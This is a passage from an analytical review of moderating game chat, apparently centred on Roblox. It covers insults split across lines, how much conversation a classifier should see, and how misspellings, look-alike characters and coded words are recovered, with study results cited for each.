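Kaushik and Hasan recommend judging conversations instead of individual messages, but warn that doing this for everyone would sharply increase the computing required and might be unsustainable with millions of users. They suggest reserving the closer check for users whose messages the filter has blocked more than a set number of times. A slower, better model would check these users' messages, perhaps with help from human moderators, and each user's record would carry over from game to game.

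This could save a lot of work, since a small group of users sent most of the blocked messages in the audit. But counting blocks only identifies users the filter already catches. If every fragment Bo sends looks harmless, the filter never blocks Bo, so Bo never qualifies for the closer check.

The platform should therefore join every player's last four lines, remove the spaces and search the result for known words, which takes very little computing. Kaushik and Hasan recommend this sort of string matching for misspellings and mixed characters, and it also works on joined lines. The platform can then send any match to an LLM, along with new lines from players with several recent blocks.

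Without such a test, a stack of small and large models like Roblox's makes it harder to join split messages. A small model that receives "per" by itself will correctly classify it as harmless with high confidence, so the line never reaches the large model, which could have detected the insult from the surrounding lines.

To catch split messages, a moderator needs to read only a few lines at a time and judge the newest. The researchers gave each of their 50-line blocks a single verdict to find material to read, but a flag on a whole block doesn't tell a live system which lines to hide. They kept the blocks to 50 lines partly because language models tend to neglect the middle of a long text.

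### Fragments that joining can't reach

Joining each sender's lines misses insults that two people split between them. If Bo writes "dana is a flum" and a friend adds "per", neither has sent the whole insult. The moderator could join lines across senders, but harmless lines from different people would then form insults by accident much more often. Roblox says the second version of PII Classifier can detect people exchanging personal information collaboratively, but its model card has no separate figure for this.

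The pieces can also arrive in different sessions, or partly in public chat and partly in private messages, voice or images. If Bo types "dana is a" and then holds up an in-game sign that reads "flumper", the chat log contains only the harmless half. To join such pieces, a platform has to turn speech and images into text, link records from separate systems and keep them for longer. It then stores far more of every user's conversations, even though only a few users split messages this way.

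The pieces of a split message can only be so far apart before readers fail to connect them. Strangers in a game won't connect "flum" today with "per" tomorrow, so the pieces of an insult meant for the whole server have to arrive within a short time of each other. Friends who are expecting the second half can wait much longer.

### Lines already on the screen

By the time "per" arrives, Dana has already seen "dana is a" and "flum". If the moderator blocks only the last line, she can still finish the word herself. When the player in the audit split "number" before its last letter, a filter that blocked only the second line would have removed just the "r", leaving "numbe" visible.

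The platform could hold each line for a few seconds before showing it. If Bo leaves two seconds between lines, the platform has to hold "dana is a" for at least four seconds until "per" arrives, plus the time for scoring. That makes chat too slow for warning a teammate about a monster, and Bo can get around the delay by typing more slowly. Holding only the lines of players with recent blocks would spare most players the delay, but it would again miss anyone whose fragments all pass.

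Removing lines afterwards keeps the chat fast. It protects people who haven't read them yet and lets the platform act against the sender, but it may come too late for Dana. It helps more where messages stay on the page than in Roblox games, where they disappear after a while. In most live games, the practical choice is to block the newest line at once, remove the earlier ones and save all the lines for any review.

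Some systems leave the final decision to people. Unity's *Context analysis* describes a feature of its Vivox chat service that analyses conversations to detect toxic text in real time, highlights the text in player reports and adds it to a queue for moderators.

After a match, the moderator has every line and can take longer to process them. In *ToxBuster*, Yang, Maricar and colleagues (2023) considered this use for a classifier they had trained on chat from the shooting game Rainbow Six Siege. Set to 90% precision, it flagged 82% of the players whom others had reported for their chat. It also flagged 29% of all players, although only about 5% had been reported. A platform that reviewed matches this way would have to decide what to do about the many flagged players whom nobody had reported.

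### Has anyone measured the effect of joining?

No experiment published in 2025 or 2026 appears to isolate how much joining messages helps a moderator detect split harassment in game chat. Most tests can't measure this because they score one message at a time. *ShriNep@EEUCA 2026* (2026) describes a 2026 competition on toxic chat in World of Tanks that worked this way. Pulipaka (2026), in *PSK@EEUCA 2026*, came fourth of 35 teams with a macro-F1 of 0.62, but that score doesn't show how well the system detects split messages. Tereshchenko and Hämäläinen also treated each message independently when they compared classifiers for game chat, and they list this as a limitation.

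The closest experiment is the older one by Yang and colleagues. Their classifier's F1 was 77.4% with only the newest line, 78.9% with the sender's earlier lines added, and 81.7% with the team's chat and everything broadcast to all players added as well. The 1.5-point gain from the sender's earlier lines is hard to distinguish from chance, because the F1 without context had a standard deviation of 1.3 points across repeated runs. The messages were also ordinary toxic ones, and players had probably split few of them on purpose, so a small average gain could hide a large gain on split messages.

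Roblox reports a much bigger improvement in detecting personal information. On its internal test set, F1 rose from 63.4% with the first version of PII Classifier to 90.5% with the second, which also takes other people's lines. But Roblox also changed the training data and went from 17 languages to 189. The second version beats the first even when both receive only the sender's text, so the extra conversation can't explain the whole gain. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of joining lines, because the first version already took a snippet of several chat lines.

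Kaushik and Hasan conclude from their audit that Roblox largely judged messages one at a time. But Roblox had been using that first version of the model since late 2024, and the audit's recordings come from 2024 and 2025. Some of the split requests for personal information may have got past a model that received the neighbouring lines. If so, joining lines worked less well than the argument for it suggests.

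*CST* (2026) notes that adding earlier conversation to complete messages doesn't consistently improve classifiers of harmful content. This doesn't settle the question either, because a moderator can often judge a complete message by itself but can't judge a fragment like "per" that way.

According to Open Source For You's *Roblox Open-Sources AI Safety Models*, Roblox's new public test set includes synthetic chats that spread personal information over several messages, as well as harmless chats that resemble them. A researcher could run the same model on these chats line by line, then with the lines joined, and compare the results directly.

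For harassment, a builder would have to make the test set. The builder could start with insults that the moderator flags when whole, split them where real players do, and scatter other people's lines among the pieces. The set should also include plenty of ordinary chat in which players spread harmless sentences over several lines, because joining will cause false alarms there. Each method needs its own threshold, set so that both wrongly flag the same share of harmless lines. Otherwise, joining will look better partly because it has up to four chances to flag each message.

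## Deciding how much conversation to show the classifier

Some messages can't be judged alone, even when they arrive whole or the moderator has joined their pieces. "wow dana, great job again" might be praise, a joke between friends or the fifth insult of the evening. To tell which, the moderator needs a window, a set of earlier messages to read along with the one it is judging. A longer window costs more to run and exposes more of people's private conversations, so a builder needs to know how much it helps.

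### What earlier messages add

Earlier messages can show who a message is about. "she should just quit" is harassment if the players have been discussing Dana, and harmless if they have been discussing a character in the game. Earlier messages can also show that two people are friends. "you flumper" is probably harmless between players who have been laughing and calling each other that all evening. They can also show hostility building up, as when "see you tomorrow dana" follows twenty minutes of threats. Tereshchenko and Hämäläinen say their message-by-message tests may have misclassified friendly banter and sarcasm.

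Some of the missing facts aren't in the chat. If Dana has just lost the match and nobody has mentioned it, more chat history won't explain "great job". The platform could add a line from the game's own log, such as "Dana's team lost 20 seconds ago", which is far shorter than fifty lines of chat.

### Context changes people's verdicts

In *Toxicity Detection* (2020), Pavlopoulos, Sorensen and colleagues asked crowd workers to judge 250 comments from the pages where Wikipedia editors discuss articles. One group read each comment alone. The other also saw the previous comment and the title of the discussion. The groups disagreed on 13 comments, or 5.2%. Nine were judged toxic only with context, and four only without it.

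Toxic comments were rare to begin with, so the effect is larger than it sounds. The group without context found 11 and the group with context found 16. Nine of those 16 had looked harmless to the group without context. Some of the nine may reflect ordinary disagreement, because each group gave only three judgments per comment and no two groups worked under the same conditions.

On Twitter, by contrast, context made messages seem less abusive. In *Abuse is Contextual, What about NLP?*, Menini, Palmero Aprosio and Tonelli (2021) had crowd workers label 8,018 tweets with the preceding conversation and, about three months later, without it. Workers called 18% of the tweets abusive when they read them alone and 10% when they read them with the conversation. In one example, a user swears while announcing that they are hanging up, but the previous tweet shows that this is a joke about a friend's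 awkward phone call.

Swearing accounts for much of the difference. The phi coefficient between swear words and "abusive" labels was 0.77 without context and 0.39 with it. Phi is 0 when two things are unrelated and 1 when they always go together. Context may excuse tweets less often than this sample suggests, because many of the original abusive tweets had disappeared from Twitter before the researchers could collect their threads, and those that remained may be milder.

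Workers called fewer tweets abusive when they could see the earlier conversation. When one earlier tweet was available, the abusive share was 20% among workers who read the tweets alone and 12% among those who saw the context. When six or more were available, the shares were 14% and 6%. Context therefore cut the abusive share by 42% in the short threads and 56% in the long ones, but much of the gap between 12% and 6% comes from the tweets themselves.

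Game chat probably includes both friends who swear at each other and harassers who write polite sentences that only their target will find cruel. A good window of conversation should therefore remove some flags and add others. A builder who looks only at the total number of flags might see no change and conclude that the window had no effect.

### Older classifiers gained little

People's verdicts changed with context, but classifiers of the time mostly failed to benefit. Pavlopoulos and colleagues collected labels for 20,000 more Wikipedia comments, half of them with context, and compared classifiers that read the previous comment with classifiers that didn't. They found no consistent gain. Pasting the previous comment in front of the one to be judged raised Perspective's ROC AUC from 79.3% to 81.9%, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. (ROC AUC is the chance that a classifier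 scores a random toxic comment above a random harmless one.)

The researchers attribute this to how rarely a comment's label depends on context. A classifier has few such comments to train on, and getting them wrong barely lowers its test score. Only 151 of the 10,000 comments labelled with context were toxic. A set of evasive messages would be very different, because the labels of nearly all of them might depend on context.

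Other results are mixed. In *ConvAbuse* (2021), a paper on abuse that people send to chatbots, two simple classifiers got worse as they received more of the conversation, possibly because they had too little training data. In *Context Matters* (2025), four classifiers of Twitter replies improved substantially when they also received features of the tweet being answered.

Menini and colleagues found that BERT's macro-F1 fell from 0.89 when annotators and the classifier saw each tweet alone to about 0.76 when both saw its context. The labels changed along with the input, so the drop doesn't show that context confused the classifier. Menini and colleagues didn't test a classifier that saw only single tweets against the labels made with context. The task may have become harder because swear words were no longer enough to predict the label.

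All these classifiers had to learn from a few thousand examples how a reply relates to the message it answers. An LLM has learned a good deal about conversation before it starts moderating, so the older results are a poor guide to how well it can use a window of conversation.

### Fifty earlier messages on Instagram

In *Context-Aware Detection and Victim-Centered Response Generation for Online Harassment in Private Messaging*, Lu, Ishfaq and colleagues (2025) tested an LLM on private messages, where the earlier conversation should matter a great deal. Twenty-six people aged 12 to 18, some with risk factors for suicide, donated 80,053 Instagram direct messages. Seven young adults labelled part of this collection, reading each message with the ten before it. Two judged each message independently, and a third settled disagreements.

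This produced 14,604 labelled messages. The researchers wanted to find harassment aimed at the donors, so they removed the 7,076 messages that the donors had written. They also removed three messages that they had used as examples in their prompts. Of the remaining 7,525 messages, 40 were harassment, or about one in 190.

The moderator was Llama 4 Scout, an open model from Meta, and it worked in two stages. In the first, the model read the message and the 50 before it, then gave a label and a one-sentence reason. If the label was "harassment", a second stage received the conversation, the label, the reason and instructions to be more cautious, and made the final decision.

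Lu and colleagues compared this pipeline with toxic-bert, a widely used encoder classifier, and with a majority-vote ensemble of 30 classifiers they trained on public datasets.

| System | Harassment found, of 40 | False alarms | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-stage LLM | 24 | 109 | 0.18 | 0.60 | 0.28 |
| Ensemble | 16 | 82 | 0.16 | 0.40 | 0.23 |
| toxic-bert | 13 | 135 | 0.09 | 0.33 | 0.14 |

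The LLM did best, but about four in five of its flags were wrong. It wrongly flagged only 1.5% of the harmless messages, but there were so many of these that the false alarms outnumbered the real cases. The paper reports an accuracy of 98%, which is lower than the 99.5% a moderator would have scored by never flagging anything.

The second stage cut false alarms from 156 to 109. It could only remove flags, so it may have removed real cases too, and the paper's results don't give the number of real cases that the first stage flagged. The second stage improved precision only if that number was 34 or fewer. At 35, precision would have fallen slightly, from 35 correct flags out of 191 to 24 out of 133. Anyone adding a second stage should count the real cases it loses as well as the false alarms it removes.

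Low precision also affected the paper's other experiment, in which an LLM wrote supportive replies to 100 cases of harassment. Three evaluators found the LLM's replies more helpful than the teenagers' own in about 80% of cases, though less natural. People had labelled only 41 incoming messages as harassment, so at least 59 of the 100 cases came from the pipeline's flags. If the pipeline's precision was 18% there too, most of the flagged cases weren't harassment.

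### Did the fifty messages help?

Lu and colleagues say their findings demonstrate the importance of conversational context. The comparison in the table can't show that, because the three systems differ in much more than context. Llama is a far larger model than toxic-bert, it had a written definition of harassment, and the researchers refined its prompts over dozens of rounds. To measure the effect of context, they would have had to run Llama again with the same prompts but without the earlier messages.

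They did make one comparison that changed only the context. They gave toxic-bert both whole conversations and single messages, and it did substantially better on the single messages, probably because it was trained mostly on short texts. This is a reason not to give long conversations to a classifier built for single comments, but it doesn't show whether Llama benefited from the context.

The result for Llama is probably too optimistic as well. The researchers revised the prompts using the same 7,525 messages they tested on, so the final version may work better on these messages than on new ones. The recall of 0.60 is also based on only 40 cases, so the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.45 to 0.74. The real uncertainty is larger because the messages come from just 26 people's accounts.

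The labels are uncertain too. The first two labellers agreed on 97.2% of messages, but their Cohen's kappa was only 0.112. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

With these figures, chance agreement is 96.8%, because when almost every message is harmless, two people who flag a few at random will still agree nearly all the time. If the two labellers flagged at similar rates, both saw harassment in only about 30 of the 14,604 messages, and only one of them saw it in about 400 others. A third person must therefore have decided at least a quarter of the 41 harassment labels. Some of the pipeline's "errors" may be cases on which reasonable people disagree.

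The labellers also saw only ten earlier messages, while Llama saw fifty. If a message 30 back showed that an insult was a running joke, Llama could give the better answer and be marked wrong because the labellers hadn't seen that message.

The wording of the prompts matters even more for catching evasion. The first-stage prompt states that passive-aggressive messages are not harassment, which could rule out much mock praise before the model looks at the context. It also states that apparently harmful words aimed at someone are definitely harassment, so the model is likely to flag friends who insult each other for fun. The three successes shown in the paper all contain open insults. Several of the misses were hostile remarks about someone who could be identified only from the conversation, and the model still missed them when it was given fifty earlier messages.

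### Tests that keep the model the same

Barbarestani, Maks and Vossen (2025), in *Assessing and Refining ChatGPT's Performance in Identifying Targeting and Inappropriate Language*, asked GPT-4 whether each of 14 comments from conversations on banned Reddit forums was explicitly inappropriate. GPT-4 saw the earlier comments in both conditions, but in only one did it also see labels showing whether each comment, including the one to be judged, targeted somebody. It agreed with experts on ten of the 14 comments with the labels and nine without.

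The researchers don't treat a one-comment difference as evidence that the labels helped. GPT-4 had the earlier comments both times, so the test couldn't show whether the conversation helped. The labels were also confusing, because "False" meant that a comment did target somebody. Experts had judged all 14 comments inappropriate, so a model that classified every comment as inappropriate would have scored 100%.

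Another part of the study is more relevant to identifying the target. GPT-4 was shown 17 comments that were both offensive and aimed at somebody, each with the earlier comments included. It recognised the offensive language in 16 but the targeting in only eight. Another confusing answer format may explain some of that gap, and GPT-4 is an old model, but a builder should still check that a moderator can work out who "she" is before assuming that showing it earlier comments will be enough.

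Results from different models are hard to compare because changing the model alone can make more difference than many changes in context would. When Barbarestani and colleagues replaced GPT-4 with GPT-4o and kept the prompt the same, agreement with the experts on targeting fell from a kappa of 0.65 to 0.54.

*"You" Is Not Toxic* (Yue and Vance, 2026) reports the largest test of how context affects recent models. Yue and Vance ran Claude Haiku 5.5 and an open model, Qwen2.5-7B, on 1.25 million news comments, and several other LLMs on a 5% sample. Each model judged each reply twice, once alone and once with the comment it answered.

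Without context, the models tended to mistake the word "you" for a sign of hostility. Among comments that crowd workers considered non-toxic, Haiku flagged 12% of those with no "you" or similar word and 51% of those with four or more. Replies deep in a thread address people more often, so discussions appeared to grow more toxic as they went on when measured by Haiku's flags, but the crowd's labels showed a slight decline.

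Showing the previous comment didn't help, though it should have made clear that the writer was saying "you" just because they were answering someone. Among replies, the gap between Haiku's trend and the crowd's grew from 1.29 to 1.59 percentage points per level of reply when the previous comment was shown. Claude Sonnet 5.5's gap hardly changed, from 1.41 to 1.42. When both the reply and the previous comment addressed somebody, Haiku wrongly flagged 36% of non-toxic first-level replies and 50% of those at least five levels down.

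The original crowd workers read each comment alone, but a different group relabelled 9,903 of the replies with the previous comment in view. People were more lenient with context, and the second group called 1.2% of the replies toxic, against 7.2% for the original workers. Haiku's distortion was even larger when Yue and Vance measured it against the second group's labels, which suggests that Haiku wasn't detecting something the original workers had missed for lack of context.

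Seeing the previous comment helped Haiku find toxic replies mainly when that comment was civil. Haiku flagged 65% of toxic replies to civil comments without context and 73% with it, but for toxic replies to toxic comments the figure rose only from 68% to 69%. With context, Qwen flagged 27% of toxic replies to civil comments and 17% of those to toxic ones. These models apparently treat a hostile reply as milder when it follows another hostile comment. That could be a serious weakness when ten people are insulting Dana at once, because each insult in the window may make the next one seem milder.

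These results show that adding context can increase false alarms, even in a recent model. The test data were ordinary news comments, with a single earlier comment as context, so the results don't show how well context exposes disguised harassment. Conversations in which people address each other directly, such as team chat, deserve particular attention in testing.

### Choosing the window

A short window can miss the start of a quarrel. On a busy server, fifty lines may cover two minutes, so by the tenth polite suggestion that Dana leave, the ninth will be long out of view. Even a very long window can be too short. *Toxicity Ahead* (2025) used LLMs to forecast which discussions on the programming site GitHub would turn toxic. It gave them every comment before the first toxic one, up to 32,000 tokens. When a discussion was too long, it deleted the earliest comments, which may have included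 the start of the dispute.

Choosing messages by the people involved would often work better than taking the most recent ones. To judge Bo's message to Dana, the platform could supply the last ten messages between the two of them, even if these span several evenings. It could also note how many times Bo has written to her without an answer, or whether she has muted Bo. A short note like this may be more useful than fifty lines from other players.

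Long windows can also dilute the model's attention, which is partly why Kaushik and Hasan kept their blocks of chat short. Similarly, human annotators tended to ignore all of the earlier discussion when Pavlopoulos and colleagues showed them more of it. The researchers went back to showing a single earlier comment and asked whether it was more or less toxic than the one being judged, which forced annotators to read it. A builder could try to make an LLM use the context in a similar way, by asking it to name the person a message is about and point to the earlier line that identifies them.

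The model may also flag the last speaker for somebody else's abuse. If Bo insults Dana five times and she answers "leave me alone", most of the conversation is hostile but her message is harmless. Lu and colleagues marked the message to be judged and instructed the model to answer "no" if only an earlier message was harassment. A test set should include many replies from victims.

The extra computation needed to read earlier lines depends on the kind of moderator. With a 500-token policy and 8-token lines, as before, fifty earlier lines raise a prompted LLM's input from 508 tokens to 908, an increase of 79%. They would raise an encoder's input from 8 tokens to 408, or 51 times as many, if it could accept that much text.

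Privacy may limit the window more than cost does. With a window of fifty, the moderator reads each line up to 51 times, and every check on Bo also exposes what Dana and everyone else wrote. If an outside company runs the model, the platform sends that company large parts of people's conversations to judge single lines. In the Instagram study, the donors consented and software removed names before the researchers saw anything, but a donated archive also contains what other people wrote to the donor. A platform can limit the exposure by discarding the window after each decision unless somebody will review a flag.

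The best evidence of whether a message was a joke may come after it. Bo was probably joking if Dana answers "haha shut up" and keeps playing, but probably not if she leaves the server at once. A live moderator can't wait for her reaction, but it could recheck doubtful messages a minute later.

A builder can find the right length by running the same model and prompt with 0, 1, 5, 10 and 50 earlier messages and comparing the results with labels from people who have read the whole conversation. As with joined lines, each version needs a threshold that produces the same false positive rate. One extra run should use ten messages from an unrelated conversation. If these help as much as the real ones, the gain doesn't come from context. The builder should report results separately for messages whose correct label depends on context, because ordinary chat may contain too few of them to move the average.

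### Which kinds of evasion does conversation expose?

None of these experiments gives separate results for each evasion technique. The verdicts below therefore rest mainly on where the missing information is.

| Technique | Does conversation help? | Where the missing information is |
|---|---|---|
| Split message | Yes, it is essential | A few lines up |
| Probing | Yes | In the sender's recent history |
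| Sarcastic abuse | Often | In the chat, or only in the game's log |
| Rewording | Sometimes | Mostly in the message itself |
| Coded word | A little | Often outside the chat |
| Altered spelling | Rarely | Usually in the message itself |
| Look-alike characters | Hardly ever | In the message itself |

Conversation helps most when it contains what the message leaves out, as with "per". "f1ump3r" is already complete, so adding fifty lines of chat would only give the model more text to misread.

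Coded words are harder to interpret from a chat because the friends using them may have agreed that "7" means "flumper" months ago in another app. The chat might show that Dana gets upset whenever somebody types "7", which is a good reason to look more closely, but it usually won't show what "7" means.

Earlier messages only sometimes help the model detect mock praise. If Bo spent the last ten minutes complaining about Dana's playing, those complaints are good evidence that "so lucky to have you" is sarcastic. If Bo has said nothing all evening and Dana has just lost the match, the line from the game log will help more than the chat. When neither contains a clue, the model can use only the wording of the message, and a longer window won't help.

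## Recognising altered spelling and coded words

A program can often recover an altered spelling, such as "f1ump3r" for "flumper", from the message alone. To recognise a coded word, such as "7" for "flumper", a moderator needs a definition or enough examples from the group that uses it.

A builder should measure performance on altered spelling and coded words separately, because an average over both would hide the fact that a system may undo every misspelling and still miss every coded word.

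### How a changed letter confuses a model

Before a language model processes a message, software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. A common word such as "garden" is usually one token and appears in a huge number of sentences in the model's training data. The altered spelling "g4rd3n" might become "g", "4", "rd", "3" and "n". The exact split depends on the model, but few sentences in its training data will have contained those pieces in that order.

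Large models are trained on enough misspelled text to recognise many such words. Okatsu, Takada and colleagues (2026) found in *Understanding Interpretation Difficulty in Harmful Online Communication* that open models from OpenAI could sometimes interpret words with swapped or added symbols when given enough of the surrounding chat. A small encoder trained on a few thousand cleanly written comments has been exposed to far fewer misspellings, so it can benefit more from software that corrects the spelling first.

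### Repairing the spelling

Computers store each character as a number from the Unicode standard, and two characters that look alike can have different numbers. For example, Unicode has separate characters for certain bold or extra-wide letters. A form of Unicode normalisation called NFKC converts these variants into ordinary letters. It is fast and rarely does damage, so a platform can run it on every message.

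Other changes need more care. Users can put invisible characters inside a word without changing how it looks. Deleting these characters everywhere would break up certain emoji and misspell words in Persian, so the software should delete them only between Latin letters. Removing accents can change a word's meaning, as when the German "schön" (beautiful) becomes "schon" (already).

Normalisation doesn't change the Cyrillic "е", because it is a different letter that only looks like the Latin one. The moderator needs a look-alike table to convert it. The Unicode Consortium publishes one, and a builder can add digits and symbols, such as 3 for "e". Applying the table to everything would garble messages in Russian and turn "3 lives left" into "e lives left", so it is safer to apply it only to words that mix alphabets or have digits among their letters. Some characters can stand for more than one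 letter, such as the 1 in "f1ump3r", which could be an "l" or an "i". The software should try both and check each result against its word list. The table won't restore digits that stand for sounds, such as the 8 in "d8ing", which Kaushik and Hasan found in Roblox chat.

Sound-based matching converts each word into a code for its pronunciation and compares the codes. Metaphone, an old algorithm for English, treats "ph" as "f", ignores most doubled letters and drops every vowel after the first letter. It therefore converts "flumper", "phlumper", "flummper" and "flmpr" to the same code, FLMPR. A match on a short code is weak evidence, because different short words often share one. For example, "flour", "floor" and "flare" all become FLR.

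### Counting the changes

Approximate matching catches many of the changes that are left. The usual measure is edit distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one word into another. To calculate it, let D(i, j) be the distance between the first i letters of one word and the first j letters of the other. Then

D(i, j) = min( D(i−1, j) + 1, D(i, j−1) + 1, D(i−1, j−1) + c )

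where c is 0 if the two latest letters are the same and 1 if they differ. The three options are deleting a letter, inserting one, and keeping or replacing one. The calculation starts from D(i, 0) = i and D(0, j) = j, because turning a word into nothing means deleting all its letters.

Here are the distances from "flumper" for some words a player might type:

| Typed word | Changes needed to reach "flumper" | Distance | Disguised insult? |
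|---|---|---|---|
| flummper | delete "m" | 1 | Yes |
| flunper | replace "n" with "m" | 1 | Yes |
| flmpr | insert "u" and "e" | 2 | Yes |
| f1ump3r | replace "1" and "3" | 2 | Yes |
| plumper | replace "p" with "f" | 1 | No |
| jumper | replace "j" with "f", insert "l" | 2 | No |

No limit on the number of spelling changes separates the insults from the innocent words. If the moderator allows one change, it misses the insults "flmpr" and "f1ump3r" and wrongly catches "plumper". If it allows two, it catches all the insults but also blocks "jumper".

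It helps to run the other repairs first, because the look-alike table restores "f1ump3r" and the sound code catches "flmpr". The builder can then limit matches to one change, which avoids matching "jumper". The limit should also depend on word length, because many words lie within two changes of any four-letter word.

That still leaves "plumper", which a player might use innocently, as in "my new pillow is plumper". Exempting every dictionary word would protect this player, but then Bo could write "dana is a plumper" and the whole server would understand. The moderator has to read the rest of the sentence to tell the two apart.

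### Asking an LLM to restore the word

An LLM can attempt all these repairs at once. *Simple LLM based Approach to Counter Algospeak* (Fillies and Paschke, 2024) tested GPT-4 on 69 disguised terms that TikTok creators had used to get around moderation. GPT-4 worked out 79.4% of them from the term alone, including all 17 misspellings that produced a nonsense word. It did less well when the misspelling was itself a real word (three of five) and with emoji (13 of 21). When the researchers retried the failures with an example sentence, the total rose to 98.5%.

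A moderator probably won't do this well. Each prompt specified the kind of disguise to look for, and the researchers had refined the prompts until they worked on most terms of each kind. Every item was a real disguise, so the test couldn't measure how often GPT-4 would "restore" an innocent word. The terms also dated from 2022, and some had been in the news. Fillies and Paschke suspect that GPT-4 had learned them from that coverage and would do worse on newer ones.

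Whichever method a platform uses, the moderator should receive the original message along with the restored one. Otherwise, if the software wrongly changes "plumper" to "flumper", the moderator will judge an insult the user didn't write.

### Should string matching do this job?

Kaushik and Hasan recommend handling misspellings and mixed characters with search patterns, approximate matching and regularly updated lists of slang. They didn't test this, but they think it might work better than a language model, as well as being faster and cheaper, and would free language models for serious cases such as grooming.

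They are surely right about speed and cost. Accuracy is more doubtful, and the best evidence on it comes from Chinese. Many Chinese characters share a pronunciation, so users can replace the characters of an insult with others that sound the same. In *ToxiCloakCN*, Xiao, Hu and colleagues (2024) automatically replaced 30% of the characters in 4,582 Chinese sentences, half of them offensive. GPT-4o's macro-F1 fell from 0.796 to 0.727 with sound-alikes and to 0.754 with emoji.

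The researchers report that the macro-F1 of a plain word list fell from 0.300 to 0.003. The second figure looks wrong, because a list that flagged nothing would still score about 0.33 when half the sentences are harmless. But a drop makes sense, since an exact search misses words whose characters have changed.

Approximate matching is much better at finding the words. In *Breaking the Cloak!*, Ma, Yu and colleagues (2025) linked all characters with the same pronunciation, ignoring tone, and those with sounds that speakers of some dialects confuse, such as "n" and "l". Their software then looked for any string of characters that could sound like a word on a list of toxic terms. On the sound-alike sentences from Xiao and colleagues, it found 92.7% of the disguised characters, but only 11.4% of the characters it flagged were disguised. It flagged about 19% of the ordinary characters, and matched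 the Chinese word for "clean" to the word for "troll".

The researchers therefore added a language model to check each match. Let X be the message as the user wrote it and X′ the same message with the toxic word put back. The software calculates

log P(X) − log P(X′)

where P is the probability that the language model assigns to the whole sentence. If the result is negative, the toxic version is the more likely sentence, and the software makes the replacement. It starts with the match that has the largest gap, then recalculates the rest, because one restored word can make another more plausible. In English, a model that knew the word "flumper" should still find "my new pillow is plumper" more likely than "my new pillow is flumper", and leave it alone.

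With this check, precision rose from 11.4% to 91.0% and recall fell from 92.7% to 69.1%. The check removed about 99% of the false alarms, but also a quarter of the correct matches. On a second dataset, matching alone already had a precision of 86.5%, so the share of matches that are false alarms depends a good deal on the text and the word list.

Simply asking an LLM to restore the text worked poorly. Ma and colleagues counted a sentence as correct only if the system restored every disguised character and changed nothing else. GPT-4o had an F1 of 16.0%, against 70.0% for matching followed by the check. The check used Baichuan2-7B, a small and old language model.

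String matching is therefore useful for finding possible disguises, but it is not a reliable way to decide on them. A platform can run it on every message and send the matches to a language model, along with the likely original word. Messages without a match should still go through the usual moderation, because string matching only finds variants of words already on the list. Ma and colleagues' method has the same limit.

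### Disguises that people invented

Xiao and colleagues made their substitutions with a program, but real users are more inventive. Guo, He and colleagues (2025) collected 500 comments from RedNote, a Chinese social media platform, for *Lost in Pronunciation*. All contained a sound-alike substitution, and half were offensive. The harmless half included puns, typing errors and conventions such as "88", which sounds like "bye-bye" in Mandarin.

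The models missed offensive comments far more often than they wrongly flagged harmless ones. OpenAI's o3-mini had the best F1, at 0.672. It wrongly flagged 19 of the 250 harmless comments and missed 114 of the 250 offensive ones, an attack success rate of 45.6%. GPT-4o missed 141, and its macro-F1 works out at 0.68, compared with 0.727 on the artificial sound-alikes. The two tests used different sentences, so the comparison is rough, but it fits Guo and colleagues' complaint that artificial substitutions are too predictable.

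Disguised comments were hardest to detect when they replaced Chinese characters with other Chinese characters. Qwen2.5-72B, an open model from Alibaba, had an F1 of 0.574 on these comments and 0.891 on those that used Latin letters. Latin letters stand out in a Chinese sentence, but a sentence with a sound-alike character can make perfect sense.

Ordinary models performed worse when asked to reason step by step. Qwen2.5-72B's recall fell from 58.8% to 47.2%. In one example, GPT-4o classified the sentence "This building is sheltered from the wind" as a normal remark about a building and passed it. Read aloud in Chinese, the sentence sounds like "This idiot has gone crazy." The extra reasoning dealt only with the literal meaning, so it made the model more confident in the wrong answer.

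Giving the models the pronunciation helped. When Guo and colleagues added pinyin, the standard spelling of Chinese sounds in Latin letters, GPT-4o's recall rose from 43.6% to 50.0%, with three more false alarms. Qwen2.5-32B's rose from 52.4% to 58.0%, with two more. Xiao and colleagues had earlier concluded that adding pinyin lowered performance. That was broadly true of the three smaller models they tested, but in their own results GPT-4o improved on the sound-alike sentences, from 0.727 to 0.741.

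Current models may do much better than these, which date from 2024 and early 2025. Guo and colleagues have published their set of comments, so a builder can test newer models on it. The same idea might also help in English, for instance if the model were given the likely original of each odd word, but neither study tried this.

### What makes coded words hard

None of these repairs helps with "dana is such a 7", which contains no misspelling. Coded words are hard to recognise partly because they may be new. A model can learn a code in training only if its training data includes text that uses or explains it. Dictionaries are also slow to add codes. Okatsu and colleagues selected 100 hard messages from Discord, a chat platform, and found that 73 contained terms whose relevant meaning was missing even from Wiktionary, which volunteers update constantly.

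Most codes also have an innocent meaning. For example, "7" usually means the number seven. A model that finds a sensible reading may not consider another. In the Discord message "How much djs left?", one model interpreted "djs" as related to discounts, but it referred to the Australian department store David Jones.

The innocent meaning also gives the writer an excuse. If the platform warns Bo about "7", Bo can reply that it is Dana's shirt number. One message can't show whether that is true, but several might. If Dana wears 12, and Bo calls other players 7 whenever they lose, the excuse looks weak. A platform that wants to act on coded words therefore has to keep examples of how a user has used them.

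### A test on teenagers' slang

*Understanding Gen Alpha's Digital Language* (Mehta and Giunchiglia, 2025) tested GPT-4, Claude, Gemini and Llama 3 on 100 expressions used by Generation Alpha, defined as people born from 2010 to 2024. Many of the expressions can be friendly or hostile. For example, "Let him cook" can encourage a player who is doing well or mock one who is about to lose.

The models explained the basic meaning correctly 58% to 68% of the time. They recognised possible harmful uses 32.5% to 42.3% of the time, with Llama 3 lowest and Claude highest. Young people aged 11 to 14 scored 92% on the same task, professional moderators 38% and parents 35%.

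The young people's score is probably too high. The researchers marked the models' answers against interpretations that young participants had approved. Mehta, who was about to start ninth grade, had recruited 24 friends to create the list, according to 404 Media's *AI Models and Parents Don’t Understand ‘Let Him Cook’*. Teenagers outside that group might well have scored lower.

The models' scores aren't recall figures either, because each model received only an expression and a question about what harm it might do, with no message to judge. A model could do much better or worse at judging real conversations, which show how somebody used the phrase, than at listing the phrase's possible dangers.

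The professional moderators' score matters more to a platform. There were only 12 of them, but they did no better than the models. Sending doubtful slang to a human reviewer may therefore achieve little unless the reviewer knows it.

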